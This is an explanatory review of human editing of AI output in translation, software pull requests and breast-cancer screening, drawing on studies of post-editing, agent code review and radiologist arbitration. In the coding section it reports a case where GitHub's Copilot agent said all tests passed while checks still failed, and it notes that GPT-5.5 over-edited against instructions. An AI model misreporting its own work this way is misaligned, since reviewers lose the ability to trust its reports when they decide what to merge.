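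This is weak evidence that believing in a human author leads to better editing. The groups are tiny, Li and Daems did not test the differences for significance, and students who guessed differently may have differed in other ways. A 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken, which they describe, is more informative because the researchers deliberately misled professional translators about where the drafts came from. The translators changed and improved machine translations the most when they thought they were revising a human translation.

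That finding fits poorly with Tamchyna's suspicion that the Czech reviewers left raw machine translations alone because they assumed the texts were finished. How much editors correct may depend on whether they expect to find errors, and believing that a person wrote the text could raise or lower that expectation.

### How current systems compare with professional translators

Each year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people score the output of many translation systems alongside human translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at where the human translations ranked. In 2022 and 2023, they came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, they came first in none of the three pairs. The Japanese–Chinese translation came second, the English–Spanish one came eighth, and the two English–German ones came sixth and ninth out of 19.

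Human translations vary in quality, however. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the translated segments, depending on the language pair and year. The 2023 Chinese–English human translation ranked 12th of 16, at a time when human translations usually won. A system that outperforms one human translation may therefore still do worse than a better translator would.

The 2026 results were more favourable to people. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published scores, in which annotators marked errors and rated each segment from 0 to 100. Human translation from scratch came first out of 44 entries. Human post-editing came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every segment counted equally, but second when every document counted equally.

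The two averages differ because of speech. Each video transcript counts as one segment, while a software document can contain up to 37, so counting by document gives speech much more weight. Human post-edits averaged 83.4 points on speech and 79.7 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest systems, averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. These averages cover different documents and languages, so they are only roughly comparable. But the annotators judged the translations against the videos, and a translator who has watched a video knows things that the transcript leaves out.

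The test material, languages and translators all changed between 2024 and 2026, so the results don't show that human translators overtook the machines. The organisers had been looking for harder texts, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, and the annotators did not score every system on the same segments, so the ranks are approximate.

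Automatic judges can reverse the order in which human judges rank post-editing and translation from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to score the entries. Human post-editing had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper considers two explanations. Post-edited text may really be more polished, or the model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source and lower scores to freer ones. The human scores support the second explanation, because they put translation from scratch first. A company that used such a judge to choose between post-editing and translation from scratch could easily make the wrong choice.

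### Whether editing still improves the best drafts

We can't tell from the WMT rankings how good the drafts were before people edited them. The post-editors made the drafts worse on average if they started from the output of one of the six systems that outranked them by segment, but they may have improved the drafts a great deal if they started from a weaker system.

The errors left after post-editing may show what editors overlook. Annotators marked fewer errors per segment in the post-edits than in the translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). About 20% of the marks on post-edits were insertion points, which probably indicate missing words, compared with 8% for translations from scratch. Omissions are easy to miss in a fluent draft, as the missing "European" was for the students who overlooked it. However, the two sets of translations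 covered partly different segments, so this pattern needs checking on matched texts.

Human editing clearly helped with the French scientific abstracts, where the drafts contained many errors and the editors were specialists in the subject. The case for editing is much weaker for ordinary text translated by the best systems. When students edited the idiomatic French draft, their good edits barely made up for their bad ones.

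The time savings also vary. Professionals in the 2021 Czech experiment were not significantly faster at post-editing than at translating from scratch. According to Slator, the researchers advised companies not to expect a small improvement in a system's automatic scores to lead to much faster editing or better final texts. The translators of the Atwood novel took about half as long when they started from GPT-4 drafts. The texts, languages and systems all differed, so neither result shows how much time a company would save today.

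Translation companies already avoid editing everything. In Welocalize's production setup, about 36% of segments exactly matched a sentence in the client's store of approved translations, so the AI editor skipped them and worked on the rest. Another 19% were partial matches, where the draft was an approved translation of a similar sentence, and these accounted for 33% of the severe errors. Nunziatini and Speroni suggest that the AI editor tends to keep the faults of an unreliable draft, much as a person anchored on the draft would. They did not compare the AI editor with human post-editors, so their results can't show whether people would have made fewer of these errors.

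AI editors also over-edit. Kanojia and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to change only errors it had confirmed and to leave correct segments unchanged, but it still changed more than 98% of the documents.

### Traces of the draft in the finished text

Antonio Toral's 2019 paper *Post-editese* popularised the idea that post-edited texts differ measurably from translations made from scratch. It found that post-edited texts were simpler and closer to the structure of the source. Later tests have had mixed results, sometimes within a single study. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite Schumacher (2025), who found that students' post-edited texts had less varied vocabulary and more source-like syntax than their translations from scratch, but did not differ significantly in sentence length or the proportion of content words.

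Comparisons like this can't easily separate the draft's influence from other differences between the two tasks. The experiment with two French drafts comes closer because each student received a randomly chosen draft. One simple measure of vocabulary is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.

| | Literal draft | Idiomatic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary measure before editing | 0.506 | 0.534 |
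| Vocabulary measure after editing | 0.503 | 0.530 |

The students' edits barely changed the variety of the vocabulary, and the gap between the two drafts remained. Before editing, the idiomatic draft departed further from the English syntax than the literal one, but afterward the difference was no longer significant. The students seem to have rewritten English-sounding sentences in the literal draft while mostly keeping its vocabulary.

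Post-editing therefore doesn't have to make the language poorer. In this experiment, editors who received more varied drafts produced more varied texts. Older systems tended to produce repetitive drafts, which may be why early studies found repetitive post-edited texts. A model that follows instructions about style could weaken or even reverse this effect, but one editorial and 12 students are not enough to establish that.

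Repetitive wording left over from the machine draft is not necessarily a fault. A medicine leaflet should use the same word for the same thing every time, though readers of a newspaper editorial may enjoy more variety.

### Literary translation

The draft's influence matters more in literature, where a translation can be accurate and still lose much of what made the original worth reading. Li and Daems cite earlier studies in which machine translations of novels followed the source's structure and used less varied vocabulary than human ones. In another study, machine translation reduced creativity in translations from English into Catalan and Dutch.

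The literary passage in their own experiment, from an essay about the passing of time by the Chinese writer Liang Shiqiu, shows the difference. The machine translation asked readers to look at wall calendars "that can be torn off one by one". The human translator wrote "likewise, as for the calender on the wall", leaving out the tearing and adding a link to the previous sentence. All eight students who read the human version recognised it as human, but only one noticed that "calendar" was misspelled.

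A post-editor can repair the machine's sentence without producing the human version. The calendar sentence needs smoother wording, and an editor may fix only that, because nothing in the draft prompts the editor to leave out the tearing or link the sentence to the one before. The translator's "emerged from her book" in the Catalan story may have survived for the same reason.

Whether this limits the quality of the finished book depends partly on the system. In the Atwood experiment, post-editing lowered creativity with GPT-3.5 drafts but not with GPT-4 drafts. The experiment involved only four translators and one novel, so it doesn't show that the problem has gone away, and Gerrits and colleagues found post-edited texts less creative. But the Atwood result is evidence against the problem being permanent.

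Having another model do the polishing is not an obvious solution. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined how language models revise their own literary translations. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, changed between 13% and 29% of the words, depending on the target language. It was no more likely to change words it had generated with low confidence than other words. It seemed to revise the text as a whole, whereas a human editor is supposed to find the weak passages and leave the good ones alone.

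## Developers changing and reviewing AI-written code

Unlike translators, developers can run a draft. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code with certain mistakes, such as passing text to a function that needs a number. Tests then catch some of the remaining mistakes.

Security holes and poor design can still get through. The code might let an attacker read other users' data, or duplicate code elsewhere in the project, so that developers have to make every later change twice. Violations of unstated requirements are even harder to catch, because nobody tests for them.

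Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions. If an AI system writes both the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

### A fix that breaks something else

Suppose a pharmacy app reminds patients to order more tablets, and an AI model drafts this function in Python:

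```python
def refill_message(tablets_left):
    if tablets_left is None:
        return "Enter how many tablets you have."
    if tablets_left < 7:
        return "Order a refill."
    return "No refill needed."
```

A reviewer knows that the app sends an empty piece of text when a patient leaves the box blank, information the model lacked. Python doesn't treat empty text as `None`, so the draft would try to compare it with the number 7 and crash. The reviewer changes the first check to `if not tablets_left:`, which catches the empty text but, unfortunately, also catches zero.

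| Input | Draft | After the edit | Covered by a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | Asks for a number | Asks for a number | Yes |
| 3 | "Order a refill." | "Order a refill." | Yes |
| 30 | "No refill needed." | "No refill needed." | Yes |
| Empty text | Crashes | Asks for a number | No |
| 0 | "Order a refill." | Asks for a number | No |

After the edit, patients who enter 0 because they have run out of tablets are asked for the number again. Both versions of the code pass all three tests. If the reviewer adds a test for the blank box, the project's records will show a fixed bug and four passing tests. Only someone who ran both versions with an input of 0 would see that the edit introduced a new bug. Whether the edit did more good than harm depends on how many patients leave the box blank, how many enter 0, and how much worse it is to miss a refill than to see the app crash.

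### From proposal to merge

An AI coding agent reads a project's files, writes code and runs it with little supervision. It usually submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that developers can inspect before they *merge* it into the project's main code. The process typically has five steps:

1. The agent writes a draft and opens a pull request. Each saved batch of changes is called a *commit*.
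2. The project's servers compile the code, run the tests and look for style violations. Developers call these automatic checks continuous integration.
3. A reviewer reads the code and comments on it. The agent may revise its work, or the reviewer may add commits directly.
4. A developer merges the pull request or closes it without merging.
5. Developers or agents later change some of the lines, fix faults in them, or *revert* the pull request, which means undoing it.

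The automatic checks are useful partly because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In one case in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), GitHub's Copilot agent reported that all the tests were passing when the project's checks were still failing. After several more attempts, the developer accepted the work with two checks failing. Core developers, the most experienced fifth of the sample, merged 11% of their agents' pull requests without running any checks, and other developers merged 19% that way.

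### How many drafts developers merge unchanged

Developers merge most pull requests from AI agents, but a slightly smaller share than they merge from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found merge rates of 77% for 31,268 agent pull requests and 83% for 6,135 human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found rates of 84% for 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and 91% for human ones.

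A rejected pull request doesn't necessarily contain bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36%. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating someone else's work, and the rest had no visible explanation.

Estimates of how many merged pull requests went through unchanged vary with the definition:

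| Source | Meaning of "unchanged" | Share of merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | Nobody, including the agent, added a commit | 55% of 475 |
| *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* | No developer added a commit | About 75% of 6,819 |
| Peralta and colleagues | No visible revision after feedback and no reviewer commits | 79% of 364 |

The first figure is lower partly because it counts the agent's own revisions as changes. Claude co-authored revisions in 41% of the pull requests that changed after submission. The second figure is uncertain because the paper's methods section reports a much higher count of pull requests with developer commits than its results do. Pull requests written by people are also often merged unchanged. In the Claude Code comparison, 59% of the merged human pull requests had a single commit.

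Visible reviewer involvement also varies by agent. Peralta and colleagues found none in 165 of 167 merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11 of 49 from Copilot. Developers using Codex in 2025 reviewed its work before opening the pull request, so any edits they made then would not appear in the review. The difference therefore doesn't show that Codex's drafts needed less work.

### What people change

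*On the Use of Agentic Coding* categorized the changes made to 214 Claude Code pull requests between submission and merging. A pull request could fall into several categories, and the less common categories are left out here.

| Kind of change | Share of revised pull requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 48% | Treating a failed file operation as an error that stops the program, where the draft only gave a warning |
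| Documentation | 29% | Deleting an outdated section of the installation guide |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 27% | Moving repeated set-up code into one shared module |
| Style | 23% | Removing unused imports |
| Housekeeping | 21% | Updating the version number for a release |
| Tests | 16% | Testing a graphics-card feature that the agent had left untested |

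Bug fixes have the clearest value, because a test can confirm that the program failed before the edit and works after it. The table lists the purpose of each change, but nobody checked the bug fixes by running the code before and after the edits.

Edits that supply missing project context can be just as necessary. An agent that doesn't know about a planned release won't update the version number, and the release can't go ahead until someone does. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers who stepped in commonly added tests, adjusted the automatic checks or applied the project's conventions, and less often repaired core functions.

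Some context edits have mixed value. In one of the Claude Code pull requests, the build failed because the style checker was incompatible with a newer version of the programming language. The fix updated the checker, switched off some of its checks and let the build continue even when the remaining ones failed. This got the project working again but weakened a tool that might have caught later mistakes.

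There is little evidence on security edits. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* and *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* both use a list of ten categories that doesn't include security, so security repairs would mostly be counted as "bug fix". *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites two studies that found frequent vulnerabilities in AI-generated code and one that found it no more vulnerable than human code. None of the pull-request studies measures how many vulnerabilities reviewers catch, although model-written critiques can help people find bugs in general.

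Refactoring helps, if at all, when someone later has to change the code again. Tests can't show whether the new structure is better. A larger share of core developers' edits were refactoring and documentation, while other developers more often fixed bugs. Neither group's refactoring has a measured benefit.

Style edits rarely change what a program does. They can make the code easier to read, but software can make many of them automatically, so they are a poor use of a reviewer's time. Even so, developers reject working code for stylistic reasons.

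### Whether code that passes its tests is ready to merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In the first comparison, METR (2025) gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

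Four of the 15 pull requests passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes each to get these four ready, and 42 minutes each across all 15. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task. The repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and four pull requests are too few to show how much time an agent saves.

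METR (2026) recruited four people who maintain three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the original problem.

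To measure how consistently maintainers review code, METR had them review 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68%. Standards may have changed since the original merges, and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks. But the result suggests that reviewers often ask for changes that another competent developer would consider unnecessary, much as post-editors change parts of a finished human translation.

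If half of the drafts need work, editing helps when reviewers fix a larger share of the bad drafts than they spoil of the good ones. But the newest models in METR's comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, are more than a year old, and drafts from current models may need fewer repairs. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

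Newer models have not solved the problem. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether a project would merge a model's code. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), the top model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13% on the hardest tasks and 52% on the broadest set. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

### More code and less human review

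Evidence on how AI affects developers' speed is separate from evidence about quality, and it has changed quickly. A METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in the first half of 2025. METR began a follow-up with newer tools that August, but in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it calls the new data an unreliable signal of the current effect.

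*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. Because the increase had several causes, the researchers estimate that AI raised the rate to between 1.5 and 2.1 times its earlier level.

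The company's reviewers could not keep up. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and AI reviewers took over much of the work.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, reverts did not become a larger share of all pull requests. That doesn't show that the human reviews had been doing little good, because AI reviewers had replaced some of them, the remaining human reviewers may have concentrated on the riskiest code, and reverts are a poor measure of quality.

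### What reverts miss

A developer who discovers the refill app's zero-tablet bug will probably correct one line rather than revert the whole pull request. That correction counts as a new bug fix and leaves the revert rate unchanged. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed, including security holes, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Once other code depends on a change, undoing it can cause more trouble than living with its problems.

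When the number of pull requests grows quickly, the share that developers revert can fall even as reverts increase. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reverts per developer grew by about 1.4 times at the level of AI use in April 2026, while the number of pull requests grew by 1.8 times, so the share reverted fell. The researchers see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower decline. They also found no increase in bug fixes soon after AI-written code was merged, although their data could not link a fix to the code it repaired.

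In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for later pull requests that fixed a fault in an earlier one within 30 days, and used a language model, checked against human judgements, to confirm each match. They found that 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4.

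These pull requests date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so today's agents may do better. The method counts only faults found and fixed within a month. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote 70% of the fixes, so a company's code could be repaired regularly without its developers writing most of the repairs.

### How long AI-written lines survive

Another way to look for problems in AI-written code is to measure how soon developers change it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. They separated Devin, which works more autonomously, from four agents that developers supervise more closely.

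| Author of the pull request | Lines later changed, counting each pull request equally | Lines later changed, counting each line equally |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Supervised agent | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin | 38.0% | 23.6% |

Devin's code looks worse than human code in the first column and better in the second, but a single huge pull request supplied 42% of Devin's lines and dominates the second column. Rahman and colleagues compared code within the same projects, giving each pull request equal weight. They found that developers changed the supervised agents' lines at about three-quarters of the rate for human lines. The rate for Devin's lines did not differ clearly from the human rate.

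Other researchers have reached different conclusions. According to the follow-up by Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than those from every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found similar survival for both, but more bug fixing in agents' code. To see how much the method mattered, Rahman and colleagues analysed their own data in 88 ways. In almost all of these analyses, the supervised agents' code lasted about as long as human code or longer, but the result for Devin depended on the method.

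Code that survives a long time isn't necessarily good. Developers may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. They may also change a good line to add a feature. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up only 36% of the changes to agents' code, close to the 33% for human code.

Survival figures also describe code after review, so they don't measure what the review contributed. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that in 22% of them, a person and an agent had both written substantial parts. In another 6%, a person had written all the substantial changes.

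### Whether human edits break working code

There is little direct evidence on how often people make working AI code worse, and none of these studies reports a rate. The closest result comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who found that within a project, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a later fix. Edits that introduced bugs could explain this, but so could difficult tasks, which take more commits and leave more faults whoever does the editing. Many of the commits also came from the agents rather than from people.

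Records of merged code can't settle whether human edits improve AI-written code, because researchers rarely test the unedited version alongside the edited one. Reviewers also choose which drafts to edit, presumably the ones that look worst. So the edits may have helped even if edited pull requests later need more repairs than untouched ones.

The records can even make the wrong author appear responsible for a bug. If a developer later corrects the refill message for patients with no tablets, the history will show a person fixing a bug in an agent's pull request, even though the agent's draft had handled that case correctly.

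Researchers could often recover the agent's first version from the pull request's history and run it. But some drafts are lost because developers can overwrite the history or edit the code before opening the pull request. The project's own tests would favour the edited version, since reviewers often write tests to go with their changes. A fair comparison needs new tests from someone who has seen neither version, and maintainers who judge both without knowing which one was edited. METR's second comparison used blind review, but it had no human-edited versions of the agents' drafts.

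## Radiologists reading after an AI, or correcting its reports

A radiologist who overrules an AI may have to wait years to find out whether the decision was right, whereas a developer can check an edit by running the program. In breast screening, a biopsy can confirm a cancer soon after a woman is recalled for more tests, but if she isn't recalled, the only evidence is whether a cancer is found later. Researchers therefore often study such decisions using old scans with known outcomes.

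In breast screening, the AI's decision usually comes with boxes around the suspicious areas. In other branches of radiology, the AI may draft a complete report, which the radiologist edits and signs.

### Arbitrating an AI's recalls

Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's AI system, using scans from two London centres. They took the first reader's decisions from the original records. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every proposed recall. For the study, 22 readers worked in pairs and arbitrated 8,732 cases, with the AI's boxes on the images and the human readers' opinions on paper. They also arbitrated cases from the original two-person readings, so both sides of the comparison use new arbitration decisions.

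Only 723 of the 45,602 women had cancer, even with the long follow-up. A small change in specificity therefore affects far more women than a large change in sensitivity. These approximate counts follow from the published rates:

| Who decides | Recalls of women with cancer (out of 723) | Recalls of women without cancer (out of 44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 437 | 3,120 |
| Human reader or AI, before arbitration | 473 | 5,300 |
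| Human reader and AI, after arbitration | 356 | 1,440 |
| Two human readers, before arbitration | 403 | 3,900 |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 347 | 1,570 |

When the AI was the second reader, arbitration removed 117 correct recalls, and 33 false recalls for every correct one. With two human readers, it removed 42 false recalls for every correct one. Arbitration of the AI's recalls does more good than harm if failing to recall a woman with cancer is less than 33 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman.

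The whole process, including its human readers, recalled about 80 fewer women with cancer and about 1,700 fewer without it than the AI alone did. Compared with two human readers, it recalled about nine more women with cancer, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 130 fewer without it. Total reading time fell, even though the number of arbitrations rose by half.

Human arbitrators dismissed most of the extra cancers that the AI had found. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran the same AI on scans from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They calculated that, at services that arbitrate every recall, replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7% before arbitration. In London, the gain before arbitration was similar, from 403 cancers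 to 473, but after people arbitrated, it was only from 347 to 356. A simulation that leaves out human arbitration can therefore greatly overstate how much an AI will improve cancer detection.

### Whether the arbitrators were wrong

The arbitrators rejected 117 correct recalls. Only the human reader had proposed about 24 of these, and the AI had proposed the other 93. The details of those 93 cases make the arbitrators' decisions look much better.

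Only 13 of them were cancers that the original screening had found. Another 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and 52 were cancers that nobody found until the next screening, about three years later. Here is how often the arbitrators overruled the AI in each situation (the first two totals are estimates from the share of scans on which the AI drew a box):

| Outcome for the woman | AI recalls | Overruled | Share overruled |
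|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer found | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbitrators were very good at keeping the recalls of women whose cancers the original screening had found. But they overruled the AI almost exactly as often for women whose cancers appeared later as for women who stayed healthy, so they apparently could not tell these two groups apart. The radiologists who first read the scans had not recalled most of the women with later cancers either.

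The AI had often marked the wrong place, too. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women:

- For 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- Four had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one of them.
- For 36, it had not marked the cancer correctly.

In those 36 cases, the AI was right to flag the woman but marked the wrong area, so arbitrators who saw nothing suspicious inside the box were correct. A recall might still have led to a diagnosis, because the clinic would have taken more images, but it might also have ended with an all-clear for the marked area.

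So not all of the 93 cases are simple human errors. The clearest errors are among the 13 cancers that the original screening found and the 48 women for whom the AI had marked at least one cancer. Even some of those women's tumours may have been too small for a clinic to diagnose at the time.

The arbitrators could compare a woman's current scan with any earlier ones on file, while the AI used only the current scan. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier scans, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI arm. A radiologist who sees that a spot hasn't changed in three years has a good reason to dismiss it, but will sometimes be wrong.

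The way the AI presented its findings may not have helped, because it marked them with boxes but gave no confidence score or reason. It had drawn nearly three times as many false boxes in the cancer cases that the arbitrators dismissed as in those they recalled. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable for women with earlier scans, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are often harmless.

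Arbitrators may also hold an AI to a higher standard than a colleague. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, a panel discussed scans flagged by either a radiologist or an AI. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that women recalled after an AI flag were more likely to have cancer than women recalled after a radiologist's flag. The panel may have recalled women on an AI flag only when the signs were strong, and so dismissed correct flags where the signs were weaker. The AI's flags could also have been more accurate.

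### Second readers who can see the first reading

Sometimes there is no arbitration, and the second reader's edit is final. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this arrangement in Strasbourg with scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each did first readings. Four other radiologists then read every case with the first reader's boxes on the screen. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add a new one.

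A random draw decided whether each case came with an AI's reading or a radiologist's. Another decided whether the second reader was told which it was. The boxes looked the same in either case. Each breast counted separately, which gave 1,760 pairs of readings:

| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 corrected |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 corrected |
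| Flagged a cancer correctly | 316 | 13 wrongly dismissed |
| Cleared a healthy breast correctly | 998 | 55 wrongly flagged |

The second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, a repair rate of 48%, and made 68 of 1,314 correct readings wrong, a damage rate of 5%. At those rates, the break-even error rate, above which second readings improve accuracy, is about 10%. The first readings were wrong 25% of the time, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 82.9%. The second readers flagged seven more cancers and raised 138 fewer false alarms.

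These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary screening. Nearly two in five of these women had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in a normal screening round, and readers who expect cancer look harder for it. The second readers also had no earlier scans for comparison. In the British data that Kelly and colleagues used, first readers wrongly recalled only about 5% of women without cancer. At that error rate, second readers with the Strasbourg rates would do more harm than good, at least if false alarms and missed cancers count equally. Second readers in a real programme probably perform better, but the Strasbourg gain depended on a weak first reading.

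The counts also pool two different kinds of first reader. Sossavi and colleagues report 74.0% accuracy for the AI alone and an average of 84.5% for the radiologists alone. An even mixture should come to about 79%, not 74.7%, so the figures don't fully agree and the rates are approximate.

After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8% when the AI had read first and 85.0% when a radiologist had. Second readers improved on the AI's accuracy by almost seven percentage points and on their colleagues' by only half a point, partly because the AI raised more false alarms, which left more to correct. But second readers also treated the two differently, agreeing with a radiologist's reading 93% of the time and with the AI's 80%. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI.

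This extra scepticism led second readers to dismiss some cancers. All 13 that they dismissed had been flagged by the AI, and none by a radiologist. Most were small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres.

Telling second readers that the first reader was an AI led them to correct more of its errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew and in 13.6% when they didn't. These appear to be shares of all the AI's readings, including the correct ones, so they can't be compared with the 48% repair rate. Knowing about the AI did not noticeably increase how often readers dismissed its correct flags. Readers who knew accounted for seven of the 13 dismissed cancers, and readers who didn't know accounted for six.

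The correction rate also depended on what the AI had mistaken for cancer. Second readers corrected 63% of false alarms about large calcifications, 46% of those about tiny ones and only 21% of those about benign masses. If a better AI stopped flagging harmless calcifications, readers would be left with the false alarms about benign masses, which they corrected least often.

### An AI that checks the human decision

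An AI can also be used after people have made their decision. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which tried this on real patients in the Grampian region of Scotland. The readers and arbitrators made their usual decisions without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked at the scan again with the AI's boxes marked on it.

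The AI flagged 1,345 of the 10,889 women in this way. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra check raised the total by about 10%. A human arbitrator had previously cleared four of the 11.

The AI's flags would have been of little practical use without the senior readers, because recalling everyone it flagged would have raised recalls from about 490 to more than 1,800. With the senior readers, a fifth of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, about the same as for routine recalls.

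The senior readers checked 63% of the flagged scans in 30 seconds or less and nearly 90% in a minute or less. The recorded times total at most 18 hours for the whole panel, or about 100 minutes for each extra cancer. Quick decisions were usually dismissals. The panel recalled 7 of the 848 women whose scans took up to 30 seconds, and 5 of the 16 whose scans took more than two minutes.

As in London, radiologists overruled the AI mainly because of earlier scans. In 54% of the dismissals, these showed that the marked area had not changed. In another 30%, the area looked benign, and in 7% the AI had marked calcium in a blood vessel. An AI that could compare a scan with earlier ones would presumably have raised many fewer of these flags.

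Finding 11 extra cancers is a real benefit, but nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 dismissals were mistakes. Counting interval cancers takes about three years of follow-up, and that data wasn't available when the study appeared. The London arbitrators overruled the AI for three-quarters of the women whose cancers appeared later, so some of the Scottish dismissals will probably prove to be mistakes too.

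De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI to reduce the workload. In the main version, the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was healthy, and the extra check stayed in place. That would have cut the number of human readings by up to 31% with almost no change in recalls. The extra check alone increased the workload by 6%.

### Cancers that the AI misses

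In all these studies, people dismissed the AI's false alarms fairly well. A false alarm marks a spot for the reader to examine. When the AI misses a cancer, nothing on the screen marks where to look, just as nothing in a fluent translation shows that a word is missing.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten experienced readers from the NHS screening programme read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose many cases the AI had got wrong, with 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had flagged.

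On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from 10 cancers to five or six. The readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on these scans, 0.44 compared with 0.47, which is consistent with a less thorough search.

More surprisingly, readers cleared more of the 14 healthy women with the AI than without it, even though the AI had wrongly flagged all of them. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three of the 14 women to five or six. Low scores from the AI may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's scan on which the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the AI, and two did with it.

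Both results could also have occurred because readers became less willing to recall anyone, which would lead them to find fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The AI-assisted round always came second, and no group read the cases twice without AI, so some of the 32-point fall could reflect a general change between the rounds rather than trust in the AI. The eye-tracking results support automation bias as an explanation, but they don't show how much of the fall it caused.

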